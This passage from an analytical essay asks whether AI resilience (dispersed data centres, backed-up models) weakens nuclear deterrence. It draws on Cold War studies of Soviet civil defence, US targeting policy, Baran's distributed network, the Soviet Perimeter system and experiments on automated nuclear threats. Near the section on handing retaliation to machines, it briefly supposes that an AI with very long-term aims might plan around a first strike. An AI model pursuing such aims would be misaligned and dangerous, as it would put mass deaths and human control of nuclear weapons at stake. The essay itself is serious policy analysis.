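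That estimate depended on people leaving the cities and digging shelters. Jones assumed that about half of the American arsenal would survive a Soviet first strike. The blast, heat and immediate radiation from those weapons could kill unprotected people in at most 3% of Soviet territory. The United States could spread lethal fallout over about 15%, but only by giving up half its effectiveness against industry, and evacuees could dig simple shelters against the fallout. A Boeing study from the following year, described in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, estimated that if city dwellers walked for one day, about 27% of the Soviet population would die without digging shelters and 4% would die with them.

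Jones also thought Soviet industry was hard to destroy. He testified that the Soviet Union had put more than three-quarters of its new industry outside large cities over the previous decade and spaced the factories so that one warhead could not destroy two. He estimated that destroying a Soviet factory complex would take eight times the explosive power needed for an American one with the same floor area.

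His team then tested ways to protect machine tools, starting with the methods in Soviet manuals. They packed machinery in metal chips, covered it with soil and left it near a 500-ton explosion at a test range. A large grinding machine survived a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch with a slight dent, although about 10 is enough to collapse most factories. Someone dug up a minibike that had been buried where the pressure reached 600 pounds per square inch and drove it away. The tests are good evidence that buried machines can survive a near miss, but much weaker evidence that Soviet industry would have survived, because Soviet managers would have had to bury their machines in time.

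Jones concluded that these preparations "substantially undermine" deterrence, but he did not expect the Soviet Union to start a war. He thought it more likely that the United States, with more to lose in any confrontation, would make "increasingly costly concessions". This resembles the worry that AI resilience would encourage brinkmanship.

Senator William Proxmire asked Jones why an American attack should last only a day or two when the United States had about 10,000 strategic warheads and could attack every week for months. Jones replied that he had already assumed in his calculation that the United States would fire every weapon that survived. His reply addressed the size of the attack but not its timing, since a country that fires everything at once has no weapons left to use against people who later return to the cities to rebuild.

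### What the official studies found

In 1977 Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the staff of the National Security Council, summarised the intelligence agencies' 350-page study of Soviet civil defence for President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (Huntington, 1977, *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*). The agencies had estimated what 2,200 American weapons aimed at economic targets would do to the Soviet population, depending on how long it had to prepare.

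| Time to prepare | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

Jones estimated that 2% of the Soviet Union's roughly 260 million people would die, or about five million. That is the bottom of the official range for a country with more than a week to prepare. Jones assumed a different attack, in which the United States aimed at evacuees, but the intelligence agencies agreed with him that evacuation could save tens of millions of lives.

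They disagreed with him about the economy. Huntington reported that the Soviet Union could not prevent massive industrial damage or the breakdown of its economy. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), a public version of the study, explains why. The Soviet programme for dispersing industry had mostly not been carried out. Builders often put new plants next to existing ones and filled the open spaces at fuel depots with more tanks. Some of this is compatible with Jones's account, since a plant can be outside a big city and still be next to another plant. But the CIA saw no effort to increase the distance between buildings, which contradicts his description of widely spaced complexes.

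The CIA counted only casualties in the first month and did not assess long-term recovery, so it could not directly refute Jones's estimate that recovery would take two to four years. It also assumed that American forces would stay at their normal level of alert while the Soviet Union spent up to a week evacuating its cities, which it acknowledged was close to a worst case for American retaliation. In a real crisis, the United States would have raised its alert level as soon as the evacuation began. Jones allowed for this by assuming that American forces were fully alert.

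The agencies judged that civil defence would not make Soviet leaders more willing to risk a nuclear attack. They thought the leaders almost certainly believed that it improved the country's chances of survival, but that too much could go wrong for them to have confidence in it. Bad weather might slow the evacuation, or the attack might come while people were still on the roads. The agencies therefore based their judgment more on how unsure Soviet leaders would be than on how many deaths they would accept.

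Soviet publications were a poor guide to what Soviet leaders believed. *Themes in Soviet Civil Defense Propaganda* (Banks, 1980) found that the former head of Soviet civil defence claimed nuclear weapons would not harm the masses if people used modern protective measures. But a leading Soviet book on strategy warned that entire countries would be "wiped off the face of the earth". Evidence from after the Cold War supports the agencies' judgment. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), later studies suggest that Soviet leaders knew neither side could win a nuclear war and had little confidence that their country would survive one.

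The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was more pessimistic about evacuation. *The Effects of Nuclear War* summarises its December 1978 study, which put Soviet deaths after an evacuation at 25 to 35 million, or about 50 million if the United States targeted the evacuees. If the United States also exploded its reserve weapons at ground level to produce more fallout, 70 to 85 million people might die. The agency assumed that between a third and two-thirds of the evacuees would have little protection from fallout. It also expected that the ruined economy could not support many of the survivors.

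Estimates of deaths in an evacuated Soviet Union therefore ran from 5 million to 85 million. Much of the difference came from choices the United States would make after the Soviet Union had committed itself, and Soviet planners could not settle those choices in advance.

### Aiming at recovery

American planners began thinking about Soviet recovery before Jones testified. Until the mid-1970s, the smallest attack their main war plan offered the president used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. The Nixon administration's working group looked for smaller options and a better way to deter an all-out attack.

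In *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, Brzezinski later passed on to Carter the defence secretary Harold Brown's account of the group's reasoning. The group thought that threatening the enemy's postwar power would deter better than threatening a fixed number of deaths. Soviet civil defence might reduce the deaths by an unknown amount. Soviet leaders might also tolerate more deaths than Americans expected, since the regime had accepted millions under Stalin. The group also had moral objections to a strategy emphasising killing civilians. In effect, it was trying to deter a government that might be able to protect its people or might not care enough about them, and the resilience argument raises much the same problem about AI.

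President Nixon adopted the idea in January 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). In April his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, turned it into instructions for planners, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974). If a general nuclear war could not be stopped, American forces were to "prolong markedly" the enemy's recovery. Planners had to aim for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70% of the enemy's war-supporting economic base. They also had to target military forces that could control the recovery at home or seize resources for it abroad, and keep some weapons in reserve.

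According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine*, the 70% goal referred to facilities that accounted for less than a third of the value of Soviet industrial output, though people sometimes took it to mean 70% of all industry.

The longer a country takes to recover from an attack, the more output it loses. Suppose the attack destroys 80% of its output, which then returns to normal at a steady rate. Output is down by an average of 40% during the recovery, so the country loses 1.2 years of normal output if recovery takes three years and 4.8 if it takes twelve. If Jones was right about Soviet recovery, the economic part of *H*, the harm from retaliation, was about a quarter of what it would have been at the American pace. Planners hoped to raise it again, without using more weapons, by hitting whatever the Soviet Union needed most for rebuilding.

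Despite the moral reasoning behind the new policy, Brown found that the first war plan under NSDM-242 reduced expected Soviet deaths by only about 2%, before counting the effect of any civil defence. The reduction was small because most factories and ministries are where people live. Brown's finding, which is in Brzezinski's file, was accompanied by a report that the working group had never agreed that threatening recovery would deter better than other threats.

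Carter's officials spent three years reviewing the policy. Among other options, they asked the Pentagon to analyse a strike on 70% of everything the Soviet Union would need in order to recover. Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which Carter signed in July 1980, dropped preventing Soviet recovery as a priority, according to the National Security Archive. It aimed most of a first response at Soviet military forces, their command centres and the industry that directly supported them. The United States could attack general industry at the same time or hold that attack back for later in the war.

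The main reason was a different view of Soviet aims. A Pentagon review led by Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, concluded that Soviet leaders had a concept of victory in nuclear war and planned to dominate the world afterwards. American planners therefore wanted to convince them that their armies would lose. This moved the policy partly from deterrence by punishment towards deterrence by denial. Carter's advisers also wanted to be able to fight a limited nuclear war, because they feared that giving a president only all-out options made an all-out war more likely.

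Carter's advisers never agreed on what deterred the Soviet Union. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, agreed that it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Brown disagreed. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's main adviser on Soviet affairs, thought his colleagues were putting too much weight on Soviet military writing. He pointed out that American military writing could easily convince Moscow that the United States also believed it could win a nuclear war. Later evidence that Soviet leaders did not expect to win supports his view.

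Recovery was also very hard to predict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep targeting it, but they told Brown that they needed more intelligence to forecast it. This matters for AI because a state can slow an enemy's recovery efficiently only if it knows what the enemy would find hardest to replace.

### What a retaliator can change, and what it costs

According to the National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report*, officials who doubted the value of civil defence proposed that the United States monitor improvements to the Soviet programme and adjust its weapons or targets to offset them. A state facing an attacker with dispersed, backed-up AI could likewise change its targets, hold weapons in reserve, or build more.

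Changing targets is the cheapest of these options because it needs no new weapons. Recovery targeting means aiming retaliation at whatever the attacker would need to rebuild, to try to prolong its recovery. Stored copies of a model would be nearly impossible to find, but the attacker's industry would still depend on a small number of plants that are slow to replace.

But the targets keep changing. In 1975, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* warned that its target list would have to change as Soviet and Chinese industry and American intelligence changed. Planners took two years to turn NSDM-242 into a working war plan. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has recently doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about elevenfold in two years. Planners now have better software, but they would be tracking an industry that changes much faster.

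Retargeting to prevent recovery could also kill many people slowly, even if planners did not target homes, because survivors need the same power, fuel and transport to stay alive that their country needs to rebuild. It would leave fewer warheads to use against the enemy's remaining forces.

A country could hold weapons back and use them while its enemy was rebuilding. The remnant's first new factories would be few and valuable, so one warhead might do more harm a year after the war than on the first day. The country could also bargain with the threat of such a strike, because the remnant would again have something to lose. Proxmire had this sort of attack in mind, and evacuation is poorly suited to it. According to the National Security Council report, a country probably could not keep its cities empty for more than about a month, especially if attacks came every few days.

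The reserve, and people who could give it orders, would have to survive all that time. According to the same report, many American strategic forces in the late 1970s were unsuitable for strikes spread over a long period. A missile submarine can stay at sea for a few months before its crew runs out of food, and its home port would probably have been destroyed. The later strike might therefore have to come within weeks or months, while rebuilding takes years. Weapons held in reserve also do nothing to weaken the enemy in the first days of the war, when it could still attack again. The faster the enemy could rebuild, the less a late strike would delay its recovery.

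Building more weapons is the most expensive response, and how well it works depends on the kind of protection. Proxmire recalled the 1970s argument against missile defence, that about $10 of offence could overcome $100 of defence. Jones agreed and thought the same was true of shelters inside cities, but he argued that evacuation reversed the advantage because moving people is cheap and spreads them over a huge area. The National Security Council report supports him, describing hardened shelters as fairly easy to overcome with different or additional weapons, whereas dispersal creates more targets. Even if the United States had aimed at the evacuees, 70 to 80% of the Soviet population would have survived the immediate effects, compared with 80 to 90% if it had not.

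The same is true of small data centres. In the earlier example, a retaliator needed about 1,250 arriving warheads to destroy half of 2,000 separate sites. If the attacker doubled the number of sites, the retaliator would need another 1,250 to destroy half of them. If the retaliator expected to lose half its weapons in the first strike, as Jones assumed, it would have to build 2,500 more. Building them would take years and could look like preparation for a first strike of its own.

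The United States could change its targets fairly easily because it had so many weapons. Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, cites an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimate that 1,300 warheads would be enough to destroy 70% of Soviet industry. That was a small part of the American arsenal but is about twice China's whole stockpile today. Britain, with a few submarines, could not add hundreds of industrial targets without giving up most of its others. A state like this would need to choose a few targets its enemy could not do without, or keep threatening the capital and accept that the threat might frighten some opponents less than others.

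### Which Soviet weaknesses AI would remove

Weinstein, a political scientist at the US Army War College, thought Jones's recovery time of two to four years was far too optimistic. AI would weaken several of Weinstein's reasons, including poor coordination. The CIA thought matching supplies to needs and transport was a complex problem for Soviet planners even in peacetime. An AI planning system could reroute the surviving trains within minutes and revise the plan all day, as long as it received accurate reports of what was left.

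Another was the loss of skilled people. The Soviet Union had shelters for only 12 to 24% of the workforce at its key factories. A restored model could replace some of the engineers and planners who died, though it would lack any knowledge that nobody had recorded. It would be less useful in hospitals, because it could advise nurses but not replace them, and Weinstein expected a large attack to destroy up to 80% of medical staff, supplies and buildings. He also cites the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who expected survivors to be so numbed by what they had seen that they might fail to gather food or bury the dead, a problem that would not affect machines.

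Repair is harder to judge because it depends on robots. Boeing's plan for protecting one factory complex called for crews to work for a few days with shovels and wheelbarrows. Capable robots could do this work faster and clear rubble where fallout would keep people away. But such robots barely exist, so for now AI could direct repairs much more easily than carry them out.

Automation could also make evacuation much more useful. A long evacuation would have damaged the Soviet economy because workers had to stay near their factories or travel back to them. If machines ran the factories, people could live elsewhere for months. They might even move away gradually, years before any crisis. Jones admitted that the United States would have noticed a sudden Soviet exodus almost immediately, but a gradual move would not give an opponent that warning. Evacuation is probably where AI could improve most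 on the Soviet programme, though a government would have to persuade millions of people to leave their cities in peacetime.

AI would do little to make concentrated industry less vulnerable. Weinstein reports that 200 complexes held half of Soviet industry, and that six rail junctions loaded 80% of the country's empty freight cars. Despite official plans to disperse industry, Soviet managers built beside existing plants because it was cheaper. Data centre companies now cluster together for a similar reason, which concentrates AI compute. A government could order them to spread out, but the Soviet government failed to disperse its industry even though it had more control over it than most governments have over theirs.

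The Soviet Union never rehearsed evacuating a large city with real people. A government with AI backups could switch off a working data centre and time how long another site took to replace it, which could give its leaders better grounds for confidence in that part of the plan. They could not rehearse losing the power grid, the chip suppliers and several cities on the same day. They also could not know what the enemy would target, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the choice of targets could more than double the deaths.

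AI would reduce those deaths less than any other loss. The intelligence agencies expected 20 million Soviet casualties even if the Soviet Union had more than a week to prepare and the attack was not aimed at people. The historian Richard Pipes thought losses in the low tens of millions might seem acceptable to Soviet leaders, given what the country had already suffered. The critics Weinstein cites answered that the Soviet Union's losses in the Second World War were spread over several years, whereas leaders who started a nuclear war would bring losses on that scale to their own country within hours or days.

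## When the victim of a first strike is resilient too

The argument that AI resilience weakens deterrence holds only if the victim of the first strike cannot recover. But the victim could also scatter its data centres and hide copies of its models. The attacker would then have to rebuild while a furious enemy was rebuilding too.

The victim's resilience could make an attacker more cautious, because the order to retaliate would be harder to stop, the attacker would gain less from the strike, and the victim might eventually build new weapons. But a backup would preserve only the designs of destroyed weapons such as submarines, so retaliation in the first weeks of a war would still depend on the weapons that survived.

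### Getting the order through

Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Suppose there is a 90% chance that enough weapons survive an attack, but only a 30% chance that an order reaches them. If the two are independent, the chance of retaliation is 27%. If better communications increased the chance of an order reaching them to 95%, the chance of retaliation would rise to about 86% with the same number of weapons.

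Attackers have good reason to target communications. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* describes how the US Air Force feared during the Cold War that a nuclear attack on Washington, the telephone network, the power grid and command centres would leave the country to strike back with a damaged force. The engineer Paul Baran told Wired in 2001 that the telephone network was so centralised that an attack on American nuclear forces could have destroyed it by accident.

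Baran began working on the problem at the RAND Corporation around 1960. In *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990), he explains that fragile communications pressured both superpowers to fire first. A government that might be unable to give the order to fire later has to give it as soon as its radars show an attack, even though radars can be wrong. Baran thought the world would be more stable "if we could wait until after attack".

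Baran's first idea was to have AM radio stations relay a very short message, such as an order to fire or to hold fire. Generals told him they needed to send much more, so he designed a network with no centre. In *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), each station connects only to its neighbours and handles messages in blocks of about 1,024 bits. It sends each block along the shortest route that seems to be working, and if that route is busy or destroyed, it tries the next best. *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (Baran, 1965) describes a simulation in which 49 stations started with no information about where the others were and were routing messages efficiently within a second.

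Baran also simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations. He counted a station as a survivor only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of other survivors. With the minimum number of links, a light attack broke up the network. With three or four times as many, nearly all the stations that escaped destruction could still reach each other, even when half the grid was destroyed. Adding more links made little difference. To have a 90% chance of cutting the grid in two by severing a line of 32 links, an attacker would need about 160 weapons, each with a 70% chance of hitting. Even then, almost half the stations might be able to work together.

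The network held up well until the damage reached a certain level, then deteriorated rapidly, so good performance after a moderate attack would be a poor guide to its performance after a heavier one. Nobody built the network to Baran's design. AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls, insisted that it could not work, and in 1966 Baran decided against going ahead. His method, now known as packet switching, later became the basis of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. But Baran confirmed to Wired that the Arpanet's builders did not mean it to survive a nuclear war, contrary to the popular story.

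Dispersed AI could make such a network more useful. Baran pointed out that a country's communications may limit its choice of strategy, because choosing new targets during a war takes a constant exchange of information, while firing everything takes a single code word. Copies of a planning system at many sites could work out which weapons were left and assign them to whatever the attacker most needed for its recovery. A surviving network could also carry an order to stop. Baran told O'Neill that this was part of the purpose, but that RAND seldom mentioned it because Congress had banned research on surrender.

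The same software could introduce new weaknesses. Hays (2026) warns in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, that replacing analogue equipment in American nuclear command with digital systems could make it faster and more resilient but also exposes it to cyberattack. Baran's attacker had to destroy stations one at a time, but if every site ran the same planning system, an attacker who found a flaw in it might disable them all without firing a weapon.

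### A strike that gains less

Baran may have been thinking about recovery as well. *Nuclear survivability* (Bellovin, 2005) quotes a history of the internet which says that Baran's 1960 paper presented the network as a tool for recovering from a nuclear war rather than preventing one. Willis Ware, one of RAND's managers, remembered the aim as getting the launch order out. The ability to recover also serves deterrence, because an attacker has less reason to strike a country that can recover. This is deterrence by denial, and in the simple model it lowers *G*, the attacker's expected gain.

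How far *G* falls depends on what the attacker wants. The commenter's attacker wants the whole future without opposition, so it has to prevent any recovery. Baran wrote of making the enemy destroy "n of n stations". In the earlier example of 2,000 small AI sites, where each warhead is 80% likely to destroy its target, the attacker would have to send eight warheads to every site to be 99% sure of leaving none. That is 16,000 warheads, more than all the nuclear-armed states have combined.

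A sensible attacker would aim at power stations and chip plants, which would be as hard for the victim to replace as for the attacker. The victim would also be in a worse position to rebuild, because it would take the full force of a prepared attack while the attacker would face only the weapons that survived. If the two countries had made the same preparations, the attacker would probably recover first.

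Denial also does little to deter an attacker in a hurry. A government that wants to conquer a neighbour within a month, or believes its enemy is about to attack, gains nearly as much from disabling its opponent for a year as from disabling it permanently. And resilience could make the first strike worse, because an attacker that expected its victim to recover might hit cities it would otherwise have spared.

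### Weapons built after the war

A country that kept enough industry after a first strike could build new nuclear weapons and retaliate years later. This is an inference, since no country has ever had to do it. An attacker who believed it would still face the threat of retaliation even after destroying the victim's entire arsenal.

Write *r* for the chance that the victim manages this after its immediate retaliation has failed, and *L* for the harm the new weapons would do. The attacker then has reason to hold back when

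*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *G*.

With the earlier figures, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, an attacker that is 99.5% sure of preventing immediate retaliation has an expected loss of 5, so attacking looks worthwhile. If the victim also has a 10% chance of later building a small arsenal that could do 100 units of harm, the expected loss rises by almost 10, to about 15, which is enough to deter the attack. The prospect of later retaliation therefore matters most when the existing deterrent is almost gone.

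Rebuilding a nuclear arsenal after a first strike could take years. The Manhattan Project needed about three years to produce the first atomic bombs, in a country no enemy could reach. A nuclear-armed state would already have the designs, but it would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, working factories and a way to deliver the warheads. The United States stopped mass-producing plutonium cores in 1989 and was still struggling to restart production more than thirty years later, even without a war disrupting the work. It has thousands of old cores in storage, but most are at a single plant in Texas, which a first strike could target. The US Navy planned to take seven years to build the first of its newest missile submarines and fell at least a year behind. Truck-mounted missiles would be quicker to build, but the new arsenal would probably be much smaller and cruder than the old one.

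The attacker would probably try to stop the weapons programme. If it had kept some weapons, it could bomb each suspicious factory, or demand inspections and threaten another strike if the victim refused. If it had a 30% chance each year of finding and destroying the programme, a programme that needed five years would have only a 17% chance of finishing. Occupying the country would be a surer way to stop it, but few armies could occupy a country the size of Russia or the United States, especially after a nuclear war. An attacker with a large robot army might be able to.

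The attacker's leaders would also have to care about something that might happen ten years later. An elderly ruler might not, but an AI with very long-term aims probably would, and it might fear its victim's slow recovery more than the immediate loss of its own cities.

### Handing retaliation to a machine

A state that doubted its ability to retaliate could try to make retaliation automatic. Goldstein and Salib imagine one reason to do so, which is that AI-guided drones might assassinate a president who alone can order a launch. A resilient attacker would give the state another reason. If resilience cut the attacker's loss from retaliation from 1,000 to 15, and the attacker stood to gain 10 by striking first, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed two-thirds to deter it. A state that estimated its chance of retaliating at 60% might automate to raise it to 90%. If the attacker's loss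 fell below 10, automation would not help, because even certain retaliation would take away less than the attacker gained.

Automation also removes doubt about whether a leader would give the order. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, retell a Soviet general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

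The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if its leaders were dead. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes how it worked, based on interviews with people who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would switch it on by sending a radio bunker part of the code that unlocked the missiles. If equipment there detected both a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it would compose a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles would launch without any help from their crews. In a test in November 1984, one of the rockets relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

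Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and machines did the rest. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that the system passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. Burr and Savranskaya report that one Soviet general said his country had stopped developing the automatic trigger because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other former officials told a different story, they report, saying it had been deployed for use only in crises. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed a former Soviet missile officer about Perimeter, thought in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert.

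The United States relied more on people. Blair writes that from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

The case for Perimeter resembles Baran's case for his network. A leader who trusts it can wait out an ambiguous warning, because retaliation will still follow if the warning turns out to be true. Perimeter also would not respond to the kind of error that came closest to causing a nuclear war. Hays recounts that a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that his computers' warning of incoming American missiles was false. None of these incidents involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met Perimeter's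 conditions as Blair describes them.

But a limited war might meet those conditions. If conventional bombing had cut the general staff's communications and a single nuclear weapon then exploded near the bunker, the system could turn a war that leaders still hoped to contain into an all-out one. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, which is when the general staff would switch the system on.

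Goldstein and Salib suggest another design, which would launch unless it received a coded signal at regular intervals. This would be far more dangerous. Suppose a signal were due every hour and each signal had a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Without a second check, the chance of an accidental war would be about 0.9% a year and 35% over fifty years. A lost encryption key could also start a war.

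Machine learning would make mistakes harder to predict. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that such systems are more opaque than Perimeter's fixed rules, and that there is very little real data on nuclear war to train them with. Hackers might also trigger a launch or prevent an intended one.

### Automated threats in survey experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

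| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | "Strongly opposed" to attacking Russian forces rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up significantly | Up, but not significantly |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change, about 39% in both versions | Support for attacking fell by about 9 points |

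Participants in the first study were told outright that a computer would make the final decision. The second study left this out, which made the contrast less stark. Each member of the public read only one version of the threat, while the MPs read both, in random order. Showing them both made better use of a small sample, but it also made the difference between the versions obvious.

The MPs were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, which is puzzling because they did not think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates in that case, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. In the first study, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, but it had no significant effect on MPs' estimates. It did not make the public more supportive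 of military spending either. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

These experiments are better evidence about blackmail than about second strikes. In them, Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons first to protect a conquest, and many people doubt that a leader would carry out such a threat. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is easier to believe, so automating it would probably add less credibility. Respondents also took it as given that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies of that without showing them the software.

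### Promises of human control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, by the start of 2026 the United States, China, Britain and France had all publicly committed in some form to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia had not. The United States and China also have an informal understanding not to automate nuclear decisions. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz proposed a binding agreement among more nuclear powers, but conceded that it might be impossible to verify.

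American policy permits many uses of AI in nuclear command. Hays quotes a provision in the defence act for 2025 under which AI should not compromise the principle "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing such a decision. He also said the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. Keeping a human in the loop rules out a fully automatic launch but might permit Perimeter as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, since an official in a bunker would still give the order.

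Promises are also least likely to hold when a state thinks it is about to lose its deterrent. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection, partly because a state that does not fear losing its leaders in a surprise attack has less reason to automate. China already appears to be building such a force, which Schwartz and Horowitz expect to reach around 1,500 warheads by 2035.

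### When only one side is resilient

Deterrence is strongest when the victim is resilient and the attacker is not. The victim is then more likely to retaliate, the retaliation does its full damage, and the attacker gains less from striking first. To retaliate, the victim still needs some of its weapons to survive the first strike, or enough time to build new ones.

The forum commenter had in mind the reverse case, in which a poorer nuclear power faces a resilient rival. Without an AI industry to disperse, the poorer country could not quickly become resilient in the same way. It would be more likely to choose automatic launch systems and wider launch authority, which would be much cheaper. Resilience could then leave the rival less safe than before, because the risk of an accidental attack would be greater. The rival might be able to restore its data centres afterwards, but it would have lost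 people in a war that neither government had chosen.

Countries can also be resilient in different ways. In 1993 Blair reported that Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals, with hardened antennas for ordering submarines to retaliate. Russia has very little AI industry, so it may be well prepared to order a second strike but not to recover from a war. The United States has far more compute to rebuild with, but, as far as the public knows, only its president can order a launch. Russia's preparations would be the stronger deterrent to an attacker worried about immediate retaliation, while an attacker worried about who would be strongest in twenty years would pay more attention to American industry.

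## How resilience changes the incentive to strike first

Whether AI resilience makes a first strike more tempting depends on the attacker's chance of disarming its enemy, which losses the attacker could recover from, which losses its leaders care about, and the enemy's chance of recovery. A small model can combine these factors. Its numbers are invented, so it can show which factors matter most but not how likely a war is.

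### The prize an attacker would need

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the race to build AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a state pays a cost *I* to mount an attack. With probability π, it destroys the enemy's weapons and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. Tan assumes that a state that waits is safe, so waiting is worth zero. Attacking is better only if the prize is larger than

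*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

If the attack uses 1 unit of resources, has an even chance of success and risks 100 units of damage from retaliation, the leader would have to value victory at more than 102 units to justify attacking, which is slightly more than retaliation could destroy.

Tan does not consider whether the attacker could recover. The following extension, which is not Tan's, splits the damage into two parts:

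*D* = *w* × *H* + (1 − *r*) × *M*.

Here *H* is only the irreplaceable loss, mainly human lives, whereas in the simple model of deterrence it stood for all the harm. *M* is the loss that survivors could in principle replace, and *r* is the share of *M* that AI restores. The weight *w* is how much the leader cares about the irreplaceable loss, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

The victim might also recover. If *q* is the chance that it never does, and beating an enemy that recovers is worth nothing, the attacker needs a prize of *V*\* / *q*. In the table, the attack's cost is still 1 and its chance of success is still 50%, with an assumed irreplaceable loss of 60 and restorable loss of 40.

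| Case | *w* | *r* | *q* | Damage the leader counts | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resilience | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 102 |
| AI restores 90% of the restorable loss | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 64 | 66 |
| Leader largely disregards the irreplaceable loss | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 46 | 48 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| AI restores 90%, and the victim has an even chance of recovering | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64 | 132 |

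AI restoration alone lowers the threshold for striking first by about a third. The threshold falls by almost nine-tenths if the leader also cares little about lives. Better backups don't reduce the 60 units of irreplaceable loss, and a leader who cares little about lives but has no backups still loses 40 units of industry.

In the last case, the victim's resilience more than offsets the attacker's. The victim would need a 35% chance of recovery to bring the threshold back to about 102, or about an 88% chance if the attacker had both advantages.

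Dividing by *q* probably exaggerates this effect for an attacker in a hurry. For one with long-term aims, it could understate the effect, because the formula leaves out any revenge a recovered victim might take.

### What the threshold depends on

The 60–40 split between irreplaceable and restorable loss is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The other figures are unchanged, and the victim never recovers.

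| Irreplaceable loss | Restorable loss | No resilience | AI restores 90% | Leader's weight is 0.1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 102 | 93 | 21 | 12 |
| 60 | 40 | 102 | 66 | 48 | 12 |
| 20 | 80 | 102 | 30 | 84 | 12 |

Backups barely matter to a leader who expects to lose mostly people, but they matter far more if the country has automated its industry and moved its population out of the cities, because retaliation would then mostly destroy machines. Such a country could become much harder to deter even if its leaders cared as much about human life as anyone.

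The 90% figure also overstates the value of recovery, because it counts a factory that returns after twenty years as if it had never been lost. If a leader discounts the future at 5% a year, industry that returns after twenty years is worth about 38% as much as industry that never stopped, so restoring 90% of it counts as restoring 34%. In the 60–40 case, this would raise the threshold from 66 to 88. If recovery took two years, the threshold would be 69.

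Soot from the attacker's own strike would add to *I*. If the leader counted that harm as 10 units, every threshold in the second table would rise by 20, with the lowest going from 12 to 32.

The chance of disarming the enemy can matter more than resilience. Without any resilience, raising that chance from 50% to 90% lowers the threshold from 102 to about 12. If the chance is only 10%, the threshold is 910, and AI restoration in the 60–40 case lowers it only to 586. On these figures, an AI system that reliably found submarines would encourage a first strike more than one that could rebuild every factory.

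But Tan's attacker wins the prize only by disarming its enemy, whereas the forum commenter imagined an attacker that suffered the full retaliation and won anyway. To represent this, let the attacker win whenever the victim never recovers, regardless of how many warheads arrive. The threshold is then

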